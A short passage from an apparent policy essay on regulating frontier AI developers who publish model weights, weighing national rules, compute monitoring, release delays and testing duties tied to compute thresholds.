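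A national rule also wouldn't stop developers from publishing weights in other countries. Koonin (2026), of the Hoover Institution, argues that governments can regulate applications at home but have serious difficulty verifying what frontier developers do worldwide. Restricting D is therefore less useful, especially if a foreign competitor is about to release a similar model, but even a delay of a few months could give hospitals and software companies time to prepare.

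A dangerous model would be much harder to control after its release. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that governments might have to monitor even small clusters of chips if those clusters could run catastrophically dangerous models, and that not training such models would be far easier. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that limits on possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty, and recommend investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure instead.

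For a developer like D, the duty to test should depend on whether it decides to publish a model's weights and whether the model's compute exceeds a low threshold, but not on the developer's revenue.
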